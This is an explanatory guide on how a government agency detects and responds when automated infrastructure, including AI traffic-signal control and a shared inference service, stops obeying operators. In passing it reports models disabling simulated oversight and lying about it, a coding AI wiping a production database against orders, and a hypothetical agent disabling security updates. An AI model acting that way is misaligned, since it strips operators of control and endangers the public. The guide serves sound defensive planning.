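# When a national infrastructure AI stops obeying its operators: how a government agency detects the loss of control and responds

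## What it means to lose control of an automated infrastructure system

Traffic signals, power grids and cloud computing services all run on automated control. Instruments take measurements, software selects a response, and equipment carries it out, while a small staff monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. Loss of control means that when the staff step in, their commands no longer take effect.

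A government agency that loses control of an automated infrastructure system has to confirm that the failure is real, find its cause, keep people safe in the meantime and restore the service. AI software adds a possible cause that operators of older systems never had to consider, which is that the system acts against their instructions. There is no publicly known case of an AI in charge of infrastructure doing this. The available material consists of a long record of control rooms losing control of ordinary automation, some laboratory tests of AI models, and many scenarios.

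### The control loop

At a junction with traffic lights, sensors in the road surface or on the signal poles detect waiting vehicles. They send their readings to an automated decision-maker, which may be a timetable, a set of fixed rules or a trained AI model. It works out how long each approach should have a green light and sends the result to a local controller, a small computer in a roadside cabinet that switches the lamps. The sensors then register how the traffic responds, and the loop starts again.

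The operator interface sits above the loop and consists of the screens and controls that staff use to see the system's state and send it commands. Information travels up to the interface and commands travel down from it, and either path can fail while the other still works. Electricity control rooms have the same arrangement. According to NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, the main purpose of a grid's control software is to keep operators aware of the grid's condition and let them operate devices remotely.

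The local controller can run without the central system. When a junction is cut off from its control centre, the computer in its cabinet still has a plan to follow, so the traffic lights keep changing.

NIST, the US standards institute, calls all such equipment operational technology, a term that covers programmable systems that monitor or directly change the physical world, including transportation systems. An inference service, by contrast, consists of computers that run a trained AI model and answer requests from many users or agencies. It has no lamps or pumps of its own, and it takes in requests instead of sensor readings and returns answers instead of commands. The last step happens at the receiving agency, where another program may act on the answer or a person may read it and decide what to do.

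### Loss of view, loss of control and false displays

The most widely usable definitions come from MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020) covers a sustained or permanent loss of visibility that someone has to repair on site, such as by restarting the equipment or running it by hand. The physical process may continue undisturbed. In the catalogue's FrostyGoop incident, the attackers replaced the software on their victims' devices with an older version that had no monitoring.

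MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) describes a state in which operators cannot issue any commands "even if the malicious interference has subsided". During the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, operators were locked out of their own equipment, and crews restored much of the power manually. In 2026 attackers changed the passwords on internet-facing controllers at US water utilities. This change alone left the utilities unable to monitor or control equipment such as water towers and lift stations.

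MITRE also lists milder, temporary versions, which it calls denial. In a denial of view, for example, the interface recovers once the interference stops. An agency can wait out a denial, but a loss requires sending people to the equipment. The two look identical in the first few minutes, when somebody has to decide whether to send a crew.

A false display is worse than a blank one because staff will notice a blank screen, while a plausible display gives them no reason to look elsewhere. They may also respond to it with commands that cause the damage they want to avoid. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) covers cases in which operators receive false information while the process is in a very different state. The Stuxnet malware, for example, replayed process readings to operators while it suppressed the equipment's protective functions. MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* covers cases in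 which an intruder changes set points (the target values that a controller works towards) or sends their own commands, and the equipment responds as it normally would.

| Condition | Where the loop fails | What it would look like at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of view | The path up to the operator interface | The screen is blank or frozen; the lights may be working normally |
| Loss of control | The path down from the operator interface | Staff order flashing red and the lights keep to their old plan |
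| Manipulation of view | The path up, which now carries false data | The screen shows a normal cycle at a junction whose lights are dark |
| Manipulation of control | The path down, which now carries an intruder's commands | The controller applies green times that no engineer or approved system set |

MITRE writes about adversaries, so each of its definitions starts with one, but the conditions it defines can occur without an attacker. A failed server or a severed cable can leave operators with the same blank screen as an intruder can. As NERC (2021) describes the relevant grid reporting standard, the event to report is the complete loss of monitoring or control capability, whatever the cause. The same document refers to an analysis of 521 control-system events that grid companies reported voluntarily between October 2013 and April 2019. This is more than 90 a year, and voluntary reporting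 probably misses some.

An agency should therefore use the broad definition, in which loss of control means that operators' commands no longer take effect, whatever the cause.

### What AI researchers mean by the same words

In AI safety, "loss of control" usually refers to something rarer and much more serious. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, applies the term to situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which one or more general-purpose AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. It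 expressly distinguishes this from current AI misbehaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people cede control passively and no system ever resists them.

An unresponsive screen in a traffic control room is loss of control in the engineering sense, but it meets almost none of the criteria in the narrow AI definition. A technician can drive to the cabinet and switch the junction to flashing red, so regaining control is tedious but not extremely costly. A model that only sets signal timings also isn't general-purpose, so it falls outside RAND's definition too. An inference service that runs a general-purpose model comes closer because it is at least the right kind of system. But its operators can still regain control as long as they can switch the machines off at a bearable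 cost.

A further mismatch concerns the meaning of "control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction between explicit control, where a system follows direct orders, and looser kinds, where it interprets what people intend. The paper studies only failures of the looser kinds, on the ground that a system that takes every order literally is unsafe anyway. That may be reasonable for a developer of general-purpose models, but for the operator of a signal network, control means that direct orders take effect.

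Some AI definitions are less demanding. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that this wording arguably covers things that have already happened, such as a coding AI wiping a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The same event wouldn't count under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was simple.

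Rather than pick a winner, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

An event's place on this scale depends on its severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI from doing more and halting the damage already under way. Persistence is useful to an infrastructure agency because damage can continue after the AI is switched off. For example, switching off an AI that controls traffic signals doesn't free an ambulance already stuck in the queue it created.

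The numbers behind the scale are rough. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and judged only 12 concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. Two of the 12 involve disruption of critical national infrastructure. They had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both measures, and their chart therefore ranks scenarios by economic damage alone. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, which is the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US national risk assessment set for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The lower figure seems to fit a road or water authority better, and by that measure an incident would become a national matter much sooner than the playbook's chart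 suggests. The safety frameworks that AI companies publish offer no alternative, since Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold in them for starting an emergency response.

### Three possible causes

When commands stop taking effect, the cause may be a fault, an attack or the AI's own conduct. A fault is an unintended breakdown, such as a software error or a broken communications link. An attack is deliberate interference by an outsider or an insider. The AI's own conduct is the cause when nobody has interfered and the AI acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot constrain. These causes can overlap, as when an attacker makes an AI misbehave by corrupting its data.

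Loss of control doesn't require a hostile AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, from accidental ones. In some accidental cases, several AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene. In others, people have depended on AI for so long that they have lost the skills to manage without it. The paper is concerned with catastrophes, but the second problem also applies to a control room whose staff haven't set a signal plan by hand in ten years.

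The evidence on adversarial loss of control gives an operator reason to consider the AI's own conduct as a possible cause of a failure, but not to treat it as the leading one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. The report nevertheless concluded in February 2026, before that summer's AI agent incidents, that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control as it narrowly defines the term. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties such as self-preservation and strategic deception and rated the overall evidence "weakly plausible", which is a grade for its quality and not a probability. None of the studies showed convincingly that its results carry over to real deployments, and the models tested date from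 mid-2025 or earlier.

### What AI decides today, and where it only advises

The cause matters less if the AI doesn't control the equipment directly, as is the case in some cities. Google Research's Project Green Light uses AI and driving data from Google Maps to model traffic and recommend changes to existing signal plans. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reported that it was in use in 18 cities, including at 114 intersections in Boston, and that city engineers could apply a recommendation in as little as five minutes. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* also describes the AI's output as recommendations, as does Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*, which covers a pilot that began on July 17, 2026 and will last until the end of 2027. If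 Green Light started giving absurd recommendations, these cities could stop applying them.

Elsewhere, traffic signals often change without a person's approval. Under actuated control, an established practice, sensors call up and extend green lights according to fixed rules, with no one in the control room involved. It is not yet clear when trained models will do the same job. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports a controller that learned by trial and error and cut average delay by 34.4 percent against actuated control and 46.3 percent against fixed timings, but only in a simulation of one intersection with no neighbouring junctions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), which also covers a single intersection, found a smaller gain of 11 to 32 percent over a well-tuned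 actuated system, which would still appeal to a congested city. It lists several obstacles to use in the field, including too little testing under changing traffic.

For government inference services the evidence is much thinner, and it doesn't establish how much they decide without human review. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, observes more generally that infrastructure organisations are adopting AI faster than the methods for assuring its safety are maturing. It also gives a reason to be cautious about saying that a system only "advises". In its scenario, a grid operator uses an AI assistant for incident triage and decision support. An attacker corrupts a source that the assistant draws on, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a human operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts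 it because it looks procedurally correct. That person makes the decision only in a formal sense, and a call-taker who has stopped questioning an AI's ranking of emergency calls would be in much the same position.

### Two invented systems

Two invented examples will make the later stages of an incident easier to follow. Both give the AI more authority than Green Light has.

The signal region has 2,000 junctions with traffic signals, each with its own local controller. Every controller sends a heartbeat, a short signal showing that it is running and connected, once every 10 seconds, so the control centre should receive 200 a second. One AI issues new timings every 5 minutes without an engineer approving them first. If the AI stops issuing timings, each junction still has its local controller.

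The shared inference service answers 40,000 requests an hour for 12 government agencies, including requests for emergency-call triage. A 5-minute outage leaves about 3,300 requests unanswered. Unless a client agency has arranged its own fallback, nothing takes over when the service stops. The service can also fail while still running, by returning prompt, well-formed answers that put the wrong callers first.

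## Preparing the agency: inventory, authority to stop, and exercises

In the first minutes of a failure, staff need to know what the AI can still change, who is authorized to switch it off, and which supplier to call, even at night. An agency has to settle these questions beforehand and keep the answers on paper, because the failure may also affect the computers that store them.

Two official documents cover much of this preparation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies in the US and six other countries. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA and four other agencies. It covers AI agents, which are AI models that can use software tools and act without continuous human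 intervention.

### What the AI can change and who depends on it

CISA advises operators to list every AI component in a system and every other component that relies on one. For each AI, Stix and colleagues suggest looking at its deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances (its opportunities to affect the world) and its permissions (what it is authorized to do with those opportunities).

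The inventory should record both the AI's permissions and its affordances, meaning what it has the opportunity to do, because the two can differ a great deal. The AI in the invented signal region has permission only to send green times. But if it runs on a server that also stores the password for updating the controllers' software, it has the opportunity to do far more, and so does anyone who breaks into it.

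| Entry | Signal region | Shared inference service |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI has permission to change | Green times at 2,000 junctions, every 5 minutes | Nothing directly; it returns answers to 12 agencies |
| What else it could affect | Controller software, through a password on the same server | Any client program that acts on an answer before a person reads it |
| Who depends on it most | Ambulance and fire crews | Emergency call-takers |
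| What carries on without it | The local controllers | Only the fallbacks that client agencies have arranged |

The inference service is harder to inventory because its operator can't see what clients do with the answers. The operator has to ask all 12 agencies, and ask again when they launch something new. Similarly, when CISA launched a planning initiative called CI Fortify in May 2026, it asked all infrastructure operators to identify their critical customers and the equipment needed to serve them (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

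An inventory also goes out of date. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can now approve payments under a trusted name, and the logs look legitimate. Each inventory entry therefore needs a named owner and a review date.

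### Limits on the AI's authority

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk tasks. CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also advise operators to limit an AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop.

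Neither invented system meets this standard. The signal AI changes timings without an engineer's approval, and ranking emergency calls is not a low-risk task. Requiring a human to approve every command wouldn't solve the problem in the signal region, because the AI there issues 24,000 timings an hour and staff would end up approving them without reading them.

An agency can require human approval for unusual changes and set fixed limits on the rest. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* notes that the partner agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. CISA also advises setting thresholds at which a system returns to conventional automation, for example when the AI's output falls below a safety standard.

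The limits should be stored where the AI can't change them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a reboot. An AI could similarly change a limit stored on its own server, but not one stored in the roadside cabinet, provided it can't update the controller's software.

### STPA: starting from an unsafe command

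Engineers can choose the limits using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed. STPA starts with commands that would be dangerous in particular circumstances, whereas many older methods of hazard analysis start with component failures. This makes it suitable for AI systems, which can do harm even when every component works as designed.

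The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them. They then draw the control loop, ask how each command in it could be unsafe, and look for causes.

Suppose that one junction in the signal region stands at the foot of a motorway exit ramp. The loss to prevent is death or injury, and the hazard is a queue that stretches up the ramp and onto the motorway, where drivers arrive at full speed. The command is the green time that the AI sets for the ramp. STPA offers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

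- The AI fails to lengthen the green while a queue builds.
- The AI shortens the green while the ramp is filling.
- The AI lengthens the green too late, after the queue has reached the motorway.
- The AI ends a longer green too soon, before the queue has cleared.

In the shortened-green example, nine cars a minute come down the ramp, and one can leave every two seconds while the light is green. With 30 seconds of green in every 90, ten cars a minute can leave and the ramp stays clear. If the AI cuts the green to 12 seconds, only four a minute can leave, so the queue grows by five cars a minute. A ramp with room for 30 more cars is full after six minutes. The AI issues its next timings after five minutes, and if it repeats the command, cars will be stationary on the motorway a minute later.

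Nothing in this command should cause the local controller to reject it. The lamps never show green to two conflicting streams of traffic, and 12 seconds is an ordinary green time at a quieter junction.

The analysts then ask why the AI might send such a command. A failed sensor may be reporting an empty ramp, or an intruder may have falsified the sensor's readings. The AI may also have learned to minimise average delay across the region, even if that could mean a bad queue on one ramp. The analysts should also ask why a correction might not work. If an engineer restores the 30-second green by hand, for example, the AI may overwrite it within five minutes.

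This gives the agency a specific limit. Whenever a sensor near the top of the ramp detects stationary cars, the local controller holds the green at 30 seconds or more, whatever the AI sends. The sensor must be separate from those the AI uses, or the failure that misled the AI will also disable the limit. The analysis also shows that if the limit fails, staff have six minutes from the bad command to correct the problem.

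STPA treats people as controllers too, so the same four questions apply to the order to stop the AI. Giving the order too late is dangerous, but stopping the AI across the whole region during rush hour could also be unsafe if the plans stored in the cabinets are ten years old and traffic has changed.

The method identifies only the hazards that the analysts think of, and it doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Nobody will analyse 2,000 junctions individually, so the agency would have to group them by type and start with the junctions near motorways, hospitals and railway crossings.

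### A duty officer who may stop the AI without asking

Six minutes is too short to hold a meeting. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour". He was writing about cyberattacks, but here too the decision is delayed because nobody on shift is sure they are allowed to make it.

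Official documents only partly address who has authority to stop the AI. CISA's guidance of December 2025 recommends clear roles and responsibilities but doesn't specify who should be able to stop it. A CISA alert of November 30, 2026 came closer, urging organisations to designate personnel with authority to contain cyberattacks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The alert concerns attackers who use AI agents rather than an agency's own AI, but in the first few minutes a duty officer may not know which is responsible. A standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists kill switches and rollback among the mechanisms for halting AI agents in government, though a kill switch is of limited use until someone has permission to use it.

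The agency therefore has to write the stop authority itself, which for the signal region could take two sentences: "The duty engineer may return any or all junctions to local control at any time without approval. The engineer informs the head of operations afterwards." The document should also name a deputy for every shift and promise not to discipline anyone who orders a stop in good faith, even if it turns out to be unnecessary, since an engineer who fears for their job will wait for more evidence. Restarting the AI can require more signatures, because a delayed restart is usually less dangerous than a delayed stop.

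One tired person could shut down a public service by mistake. In the signal region this is tolerable, because the local controllers keep the lights changing and the main effect is some extra delay. A mistaken shutdown of the inference service is harder to accept, because even a short one would interrupt emergency-call triage.

Its duty officer might therefore have sole authority to cut off one client or one function at a time, after warning the call-takers. A full stop could require a second person's approval, but the officer could go ahead alone if that person doesn't answer within two minutes. Without that exception, waiting for approval would bring back the hour's delay.

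### Suppliers, logs and telephone numbers

An agency that buys its AI from a company will probably need that company's help to understand a failure. CISA sets out what to negotiate in advance. Suppliers should explain which AI features their products contain and where the models run, and should notify customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The operator, not the supplier, should control when AI features are on or off. Contracts with cloud providers should cover incident response and audits.

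CISA's list sets no deadlines for any of this, so a promise of "incident response" may mean only an email on the next working day. The contract should require an engineer who knows the system to answer the phone at any hour, within a stated number of minutes, and to join the agency's exercises. The agency also shouldn't have to request logs. MeriTalk reported that CISA's November alert recommended keeping security and operational logs on a separate platform with protection against tampering. If the supplier's system copies its logs there continuously, the agency will still have them when the supplier is unreachable or has reasons to delay.

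The supplier may also cause the trouble. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a bulletin for grid companies titled "Loss of Telecommunications due to Lack of Contractor Oversight". CI Fortify has operators plan for a crisis in which they can't trust telecommunications, the internet or their vendors. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation for weeks or months, and to rehearse replacing components or switching to manual operation.

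The contract is still useful because most failures will be ordinary ones in which the supplier is the best source of help, but the plan has to work without the supplier. Duncan Greatwood, chief executive of Xage Security, warns in the same article that disconnecting from outside networks won't remove an intruder who is already inside.

An online contact list is also useless if the agency's email, desk phones and staff directory all use the network that has failed. A printed list in the control room, with mobile numbers, a radio channel and the street addresses of key sites, costs almost nothing. Someone should ring every number on it a few times a year, because people change jobs.

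### What is binding and what is advice

Nearly all of this is advice. CISA's guidance ends with a disclaimer that all actions taken under it are voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate's document is also guidance. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre likewise advises that response plans should cover failures, misuse and loss of control of AI agents, in text that New Business appears to have reprinted.

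CISA can issue binding orders to federal civilian agencies, and its November alert refers to one of them, Binding Operational Directive 26-04. According to MeriTalk, that directive concerns which security updates to install first. Under these documents, a federal agency would not be in breach for having nobody with authority to stop its AI, although it could be for installing an update late. CISA's directives don't apply to a city's road department.

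An agency can make much of the advice binding by putting it in supplier contracts and written instructions to staff.

### Three times to measure

An exercise should show whether the plan works quickly enough. There are three intervals to time:

- **Minutes to notice** run from the start of the failure until someone on shift recognises it.
- **Minutes to decide** run from there until the duty officer orders a stop.
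- **Minutes to reach the safe state** run from the order until somebody has confirmed its effect at the equipment itself.

The exercise clock has to start when the failure starts. Starting it when the alarm sounds would leave out the slowest part of many real incidents, the time before anyone knows that something is wrong. The clock also shouldn't stop when the screen shows success, since the screen may be wrong.

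At the exit ramp, the team has less than six minutes to notice the problem, decide what to do and reach the safe state. If these steps take two minutes, one minute and two minutes, the team has a minute to spare. If they take eight minutes in total, the agency can't rely on people at this junction and must rely on the limit in the cabinet instead. The agency should repeat the exercise with the night shift and report the slowest result, because an average would hide a shift that was too slow.

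### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

The usual way to start is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a scenario together. The closest published example is a national one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the President.

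In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China to cooperate quickly in locking down networks. They couldn't do both, so they asked for faster ways to establish the cause. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might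 be compromised.

The findings on shutdown matter more to an infrastructure agency. In all four runs, the players asked how to shut down specific systems instead of everything at once, and they doubted that the government could do it. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug but had none, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In a real crisis, officials would presumably pass questions like these down to the agencies that run the equipment, and an agency without a good inventory would have to guess at the answers under pressure from the White House.

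The evidence has limits. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and 11 of those 17 were in a single run. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The findings come from notetakers' records of what players said they wanted, and nobody tested whether a targeted shutdown would work. Smith and colleagues wrote the scenario to emphasise loss of control, so the exercise is not evidence that such an attack is likely.

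### GridEx and the AI companies' own exercises

The electricity industry rehearses on a much larger scale. NERC's information-sharing centre runs an exercise called GridEx every two years for power companies and their partners. In 2023, more than 15,000 people from about 250 organisations practised restoring the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. The American Public Power Association (2025) counted more than 370 organisations in the November 2025 exercise. SecurityWeek attributes some of the growth to new ways of participating.

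In GridEx, organisations spend two days working through their own emergency plans at the same time, and then senior people hold a tabletop exercise. A road authority could copy this on a small scale, with the control room, the police and the signal supplier each acting from their own premises. This tests the contact list, which a meeting in one room can't do. Daily Energy Insider reported that communications were a weak point at the 2023 tabletop, which led to recommendations on keeping voice and data links working.

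The 2025 GridEx scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). These all concern attacks from outside, so a grid company could do well in such an exercise and still have no plan for its own AI ignoring commands.

AI companies hold exercises too. In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*.

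The AI labs' planning for a catastrophic event, as Axios described it, is mostly political. It deals with the public backlash, and Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* notes that it focuses on educating Congress, although Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* presented it as rehearsal for a rogue AI wreaking havoc on infrastructure. Many insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, but they have no agreed basis for that forecast, and at least one security executive called a related warning from Anthropic's chief executive "far-fetched". None of the coverage describes a company practising how to help a public agency restore its service. An agency that wants its supplier to practise this will have to ask for it in the contract.

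### What a tabletop exercise cannot show

A tabletop exercise is a good way to expose gaps in a plan. For example, two managers may discover that each thought the other had authority to stop the system. But the facilitator opens by announcing that something has gone wrong, so the exercise can't measure how long staff would take to notice.

Live tests suggest this is a serious omission. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks that CISA teams carried out on two infrastructure organisations at their request. At one, the team broke into several workstations and moved on to further systems without the security staff raising an alarm. At the other, staff caught and isolated the first attempt. A tabletop exercise might not have revealed this difference.

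Talking through a stop also doesn't prove that it works. The password may have expired, or the plan in the cabinet may be corrupt. People may also hesitate at 3 a.m., with real traffic on the screen, in a way they wouldn't in a quiet meeting room.

The agency can test some of this cheaply. It could post a crew at the cabinet of one quiet junction, block the control room's commands to it without telling the shift, and time the shift's response. At the inference service, supervisors could add fictional emergency calls with wrong rankings and see whether call-takers challenge the rankings.

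The agency can't learn from a drill at one junction what happens when 2,000 local controllers lose the AI at once. It can test this by switching the AI off across the whole region early on a Sunday morning, with crews standing by, although traffic will be lighter then than on a Monday.

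## Detecting that commands no longer take effect

When an automated system stops carrying out commands, or stops warning its operators of trouble, the main screen may look normal, so staff have to infer the failure from indirect signs. In the North American blackout of August 14, 2003, staff in one control room missed such signs for almost an hour and a half.

### The blackout of August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry, *August 14th Blackout*, traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where the electricity company FirstEnergy ran the grid. Its operators had too many lines and switches to watch by eye, so they relied on software that sounded an alarm whenever something changed for the worse. Shortly after 14:14, that software stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and no further alarms reached the control room.

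FirstEnergy had lost only the alarms that directed its operators' attention. The rest of the control system still collected accurate measurements, and operators could still send commands.

| Time | What happened on the grid or in the computers | What reached FirstEnergy's operators |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nothing |
| 14:27 | A major line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, calls to ask about it |
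| 14:41 to 14:54 | The main server fails, then its backup | Nothing; automatic pages go to the IT staff, who don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A second major line touches a tree and stays off | Nothing |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarm software stays frozen | Nothing |
| 15:19 | No new failure | AEP calls again; the operator replies that there have been no alarms |
| 15:32 | A third major line touches a tree and stays off | From 15:35, power plants and the regional grid coordinator call |
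| 15:41 | The line from 14:27 fails for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating" |
| 16:05:57 | An overloaded line disconnects and the failure spreads across the region | |

AEP first called the operators 18 minutes after their alarms stopped. For the next 70 minutes, the operators could learn more about their own grid from the telephone than from their alarms. They took 88 minutes in all to recognise the computer failure, and the wider collapse began 24 minutes later.

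The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

FirstEnergy's operators should have used the calls they received to check whether their screens were correct, but they trusted the screens and doubted the callers. After AEP's first call, the operator dismissed the information as inaccurate or irrelevant. The clues also went to different people, because one operator worked across the hall from the others and each operator kept a separate handwritten log. If a single contradictory report from another company had been enough to start a check of the computers, the check would have begun at 14:32.

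The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been a backup. To fix a fault, its analyst had switched off the automatic trigger for a program that estimates the state of the grid, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Because of this and a second data problem, MISO had no effective early warning from 12:15 until 16:04.

Earlier detection might well have limited the damage. The Task Force's modelling showed that the line failure at 16:05:57 would have been prevented if FirstEnergy had cut off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames the decisions and inaction of the people and organisations involved. They seem to be to blame for the late detection too, because any alarm software will eventually fail and FirstEnergy could have set up a way to find out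 when its own did.

### How often control rooms lose their systems now

Such failures still happen every year, usually without consequences for the public. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 significant failures of grid control systems in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the five-year trend was downward. In 27 of the 42, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid. None caused a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' power. A control-room outage does the most harm when something else goes wrong during it, as in 2003, when power lines touched trees.

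From 2020 to 2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and the systems were available 99.992 percent of the time. That is about 42 minutes of outage a year for each system, or one average outage roughly every 22 months, so a new operator could easily work for a year without seeing one. NERC also counts 231 reportable events of more than 30 minutes, the point at which a North American control centre must report a complete loss.

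Software was the leading cause over the five years. Problems at outside telecommunications providers accounted for only 13 of the 231 events. Several companies ran their control software at one site while the operators worked at another, and they lost all monitoring and control when the link between the sites failed. Expired software licences may have caused some of these failures. Another company lost all monitoring and control after it replaced a broken satellite clock and configured the new time source incorrectly.

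### Six signs, from weakest to strongest

An agency has no recognised test for whether its commands still take effect. According to MITRE's catalogue entry for loss of view, last revised in May 2026, "no standard detection method currently exists". Staff can still detect the problem, but they have to combine several signs and know how reliable each one is.

A frozen screen is the weakest sign, because the fault may lie in a single workstation. A clock on the screen can also mislead, because if it runs on the operator's own computer, it will keep ticking after the data stop updating. The interface should show when the latest measurement arrived from the street. At FirstEnergy, after both servers failed, the paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and the Task Force found no indication that anyone noticed.

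Missed heartbeats are better evidence, because they show that a component has stopped or that its messages no longer get through. But a controller can send normal heartbeats while it carries out no commands.

A command without an acknowledgement suggests a problem on the path from the operator to the equipment, which is the path that matters most here. But the command may have arrived and only the reply been lost, so the lamps may have changed.

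It is more serious if the system acknowledges a command and nothing happens, because some component is then wrongly reporting success and staff can no longer rely on its other acknowledgements.

A setting that takes effect and later reverts shows that something else is writing to the controller. In the signal region this is normal, because the AI issues new timings every five minutes. If a junction's timings still change after staff have excluded it from the AI's control, that is a strong sign of loss of control. A forgotten timetable or a colleague at another desk could also cause the change, so staff should check for both before drawing conclusions.

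The strongest sign is a display that doesn't match a source that shares no equipment with it, such as a police camera, a separate traffic detector or a driver who calls in. Callers can get details wrong. In 2003 a tree-trimming crew correctly reported that a tree had hit a major power line but named the wrong line, which further confused the operators because their data showed power still flowing on the line they named. A mismatch is much harder to dismiss when two unconnected sources show the same one.

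When the Blaster computer worm shut down the displays at some gas-turbine power plants, the operators shut the plants down as a precaution, according to control-system security consultant Joe Weiss in Control Global's *Loss of Control (LOC) and Loss of View (LOV) incidents* (2013). FirstEnergy's operators carried on because their display still looked plausible. An agency therefore needs independent sources most when its screens look normal.

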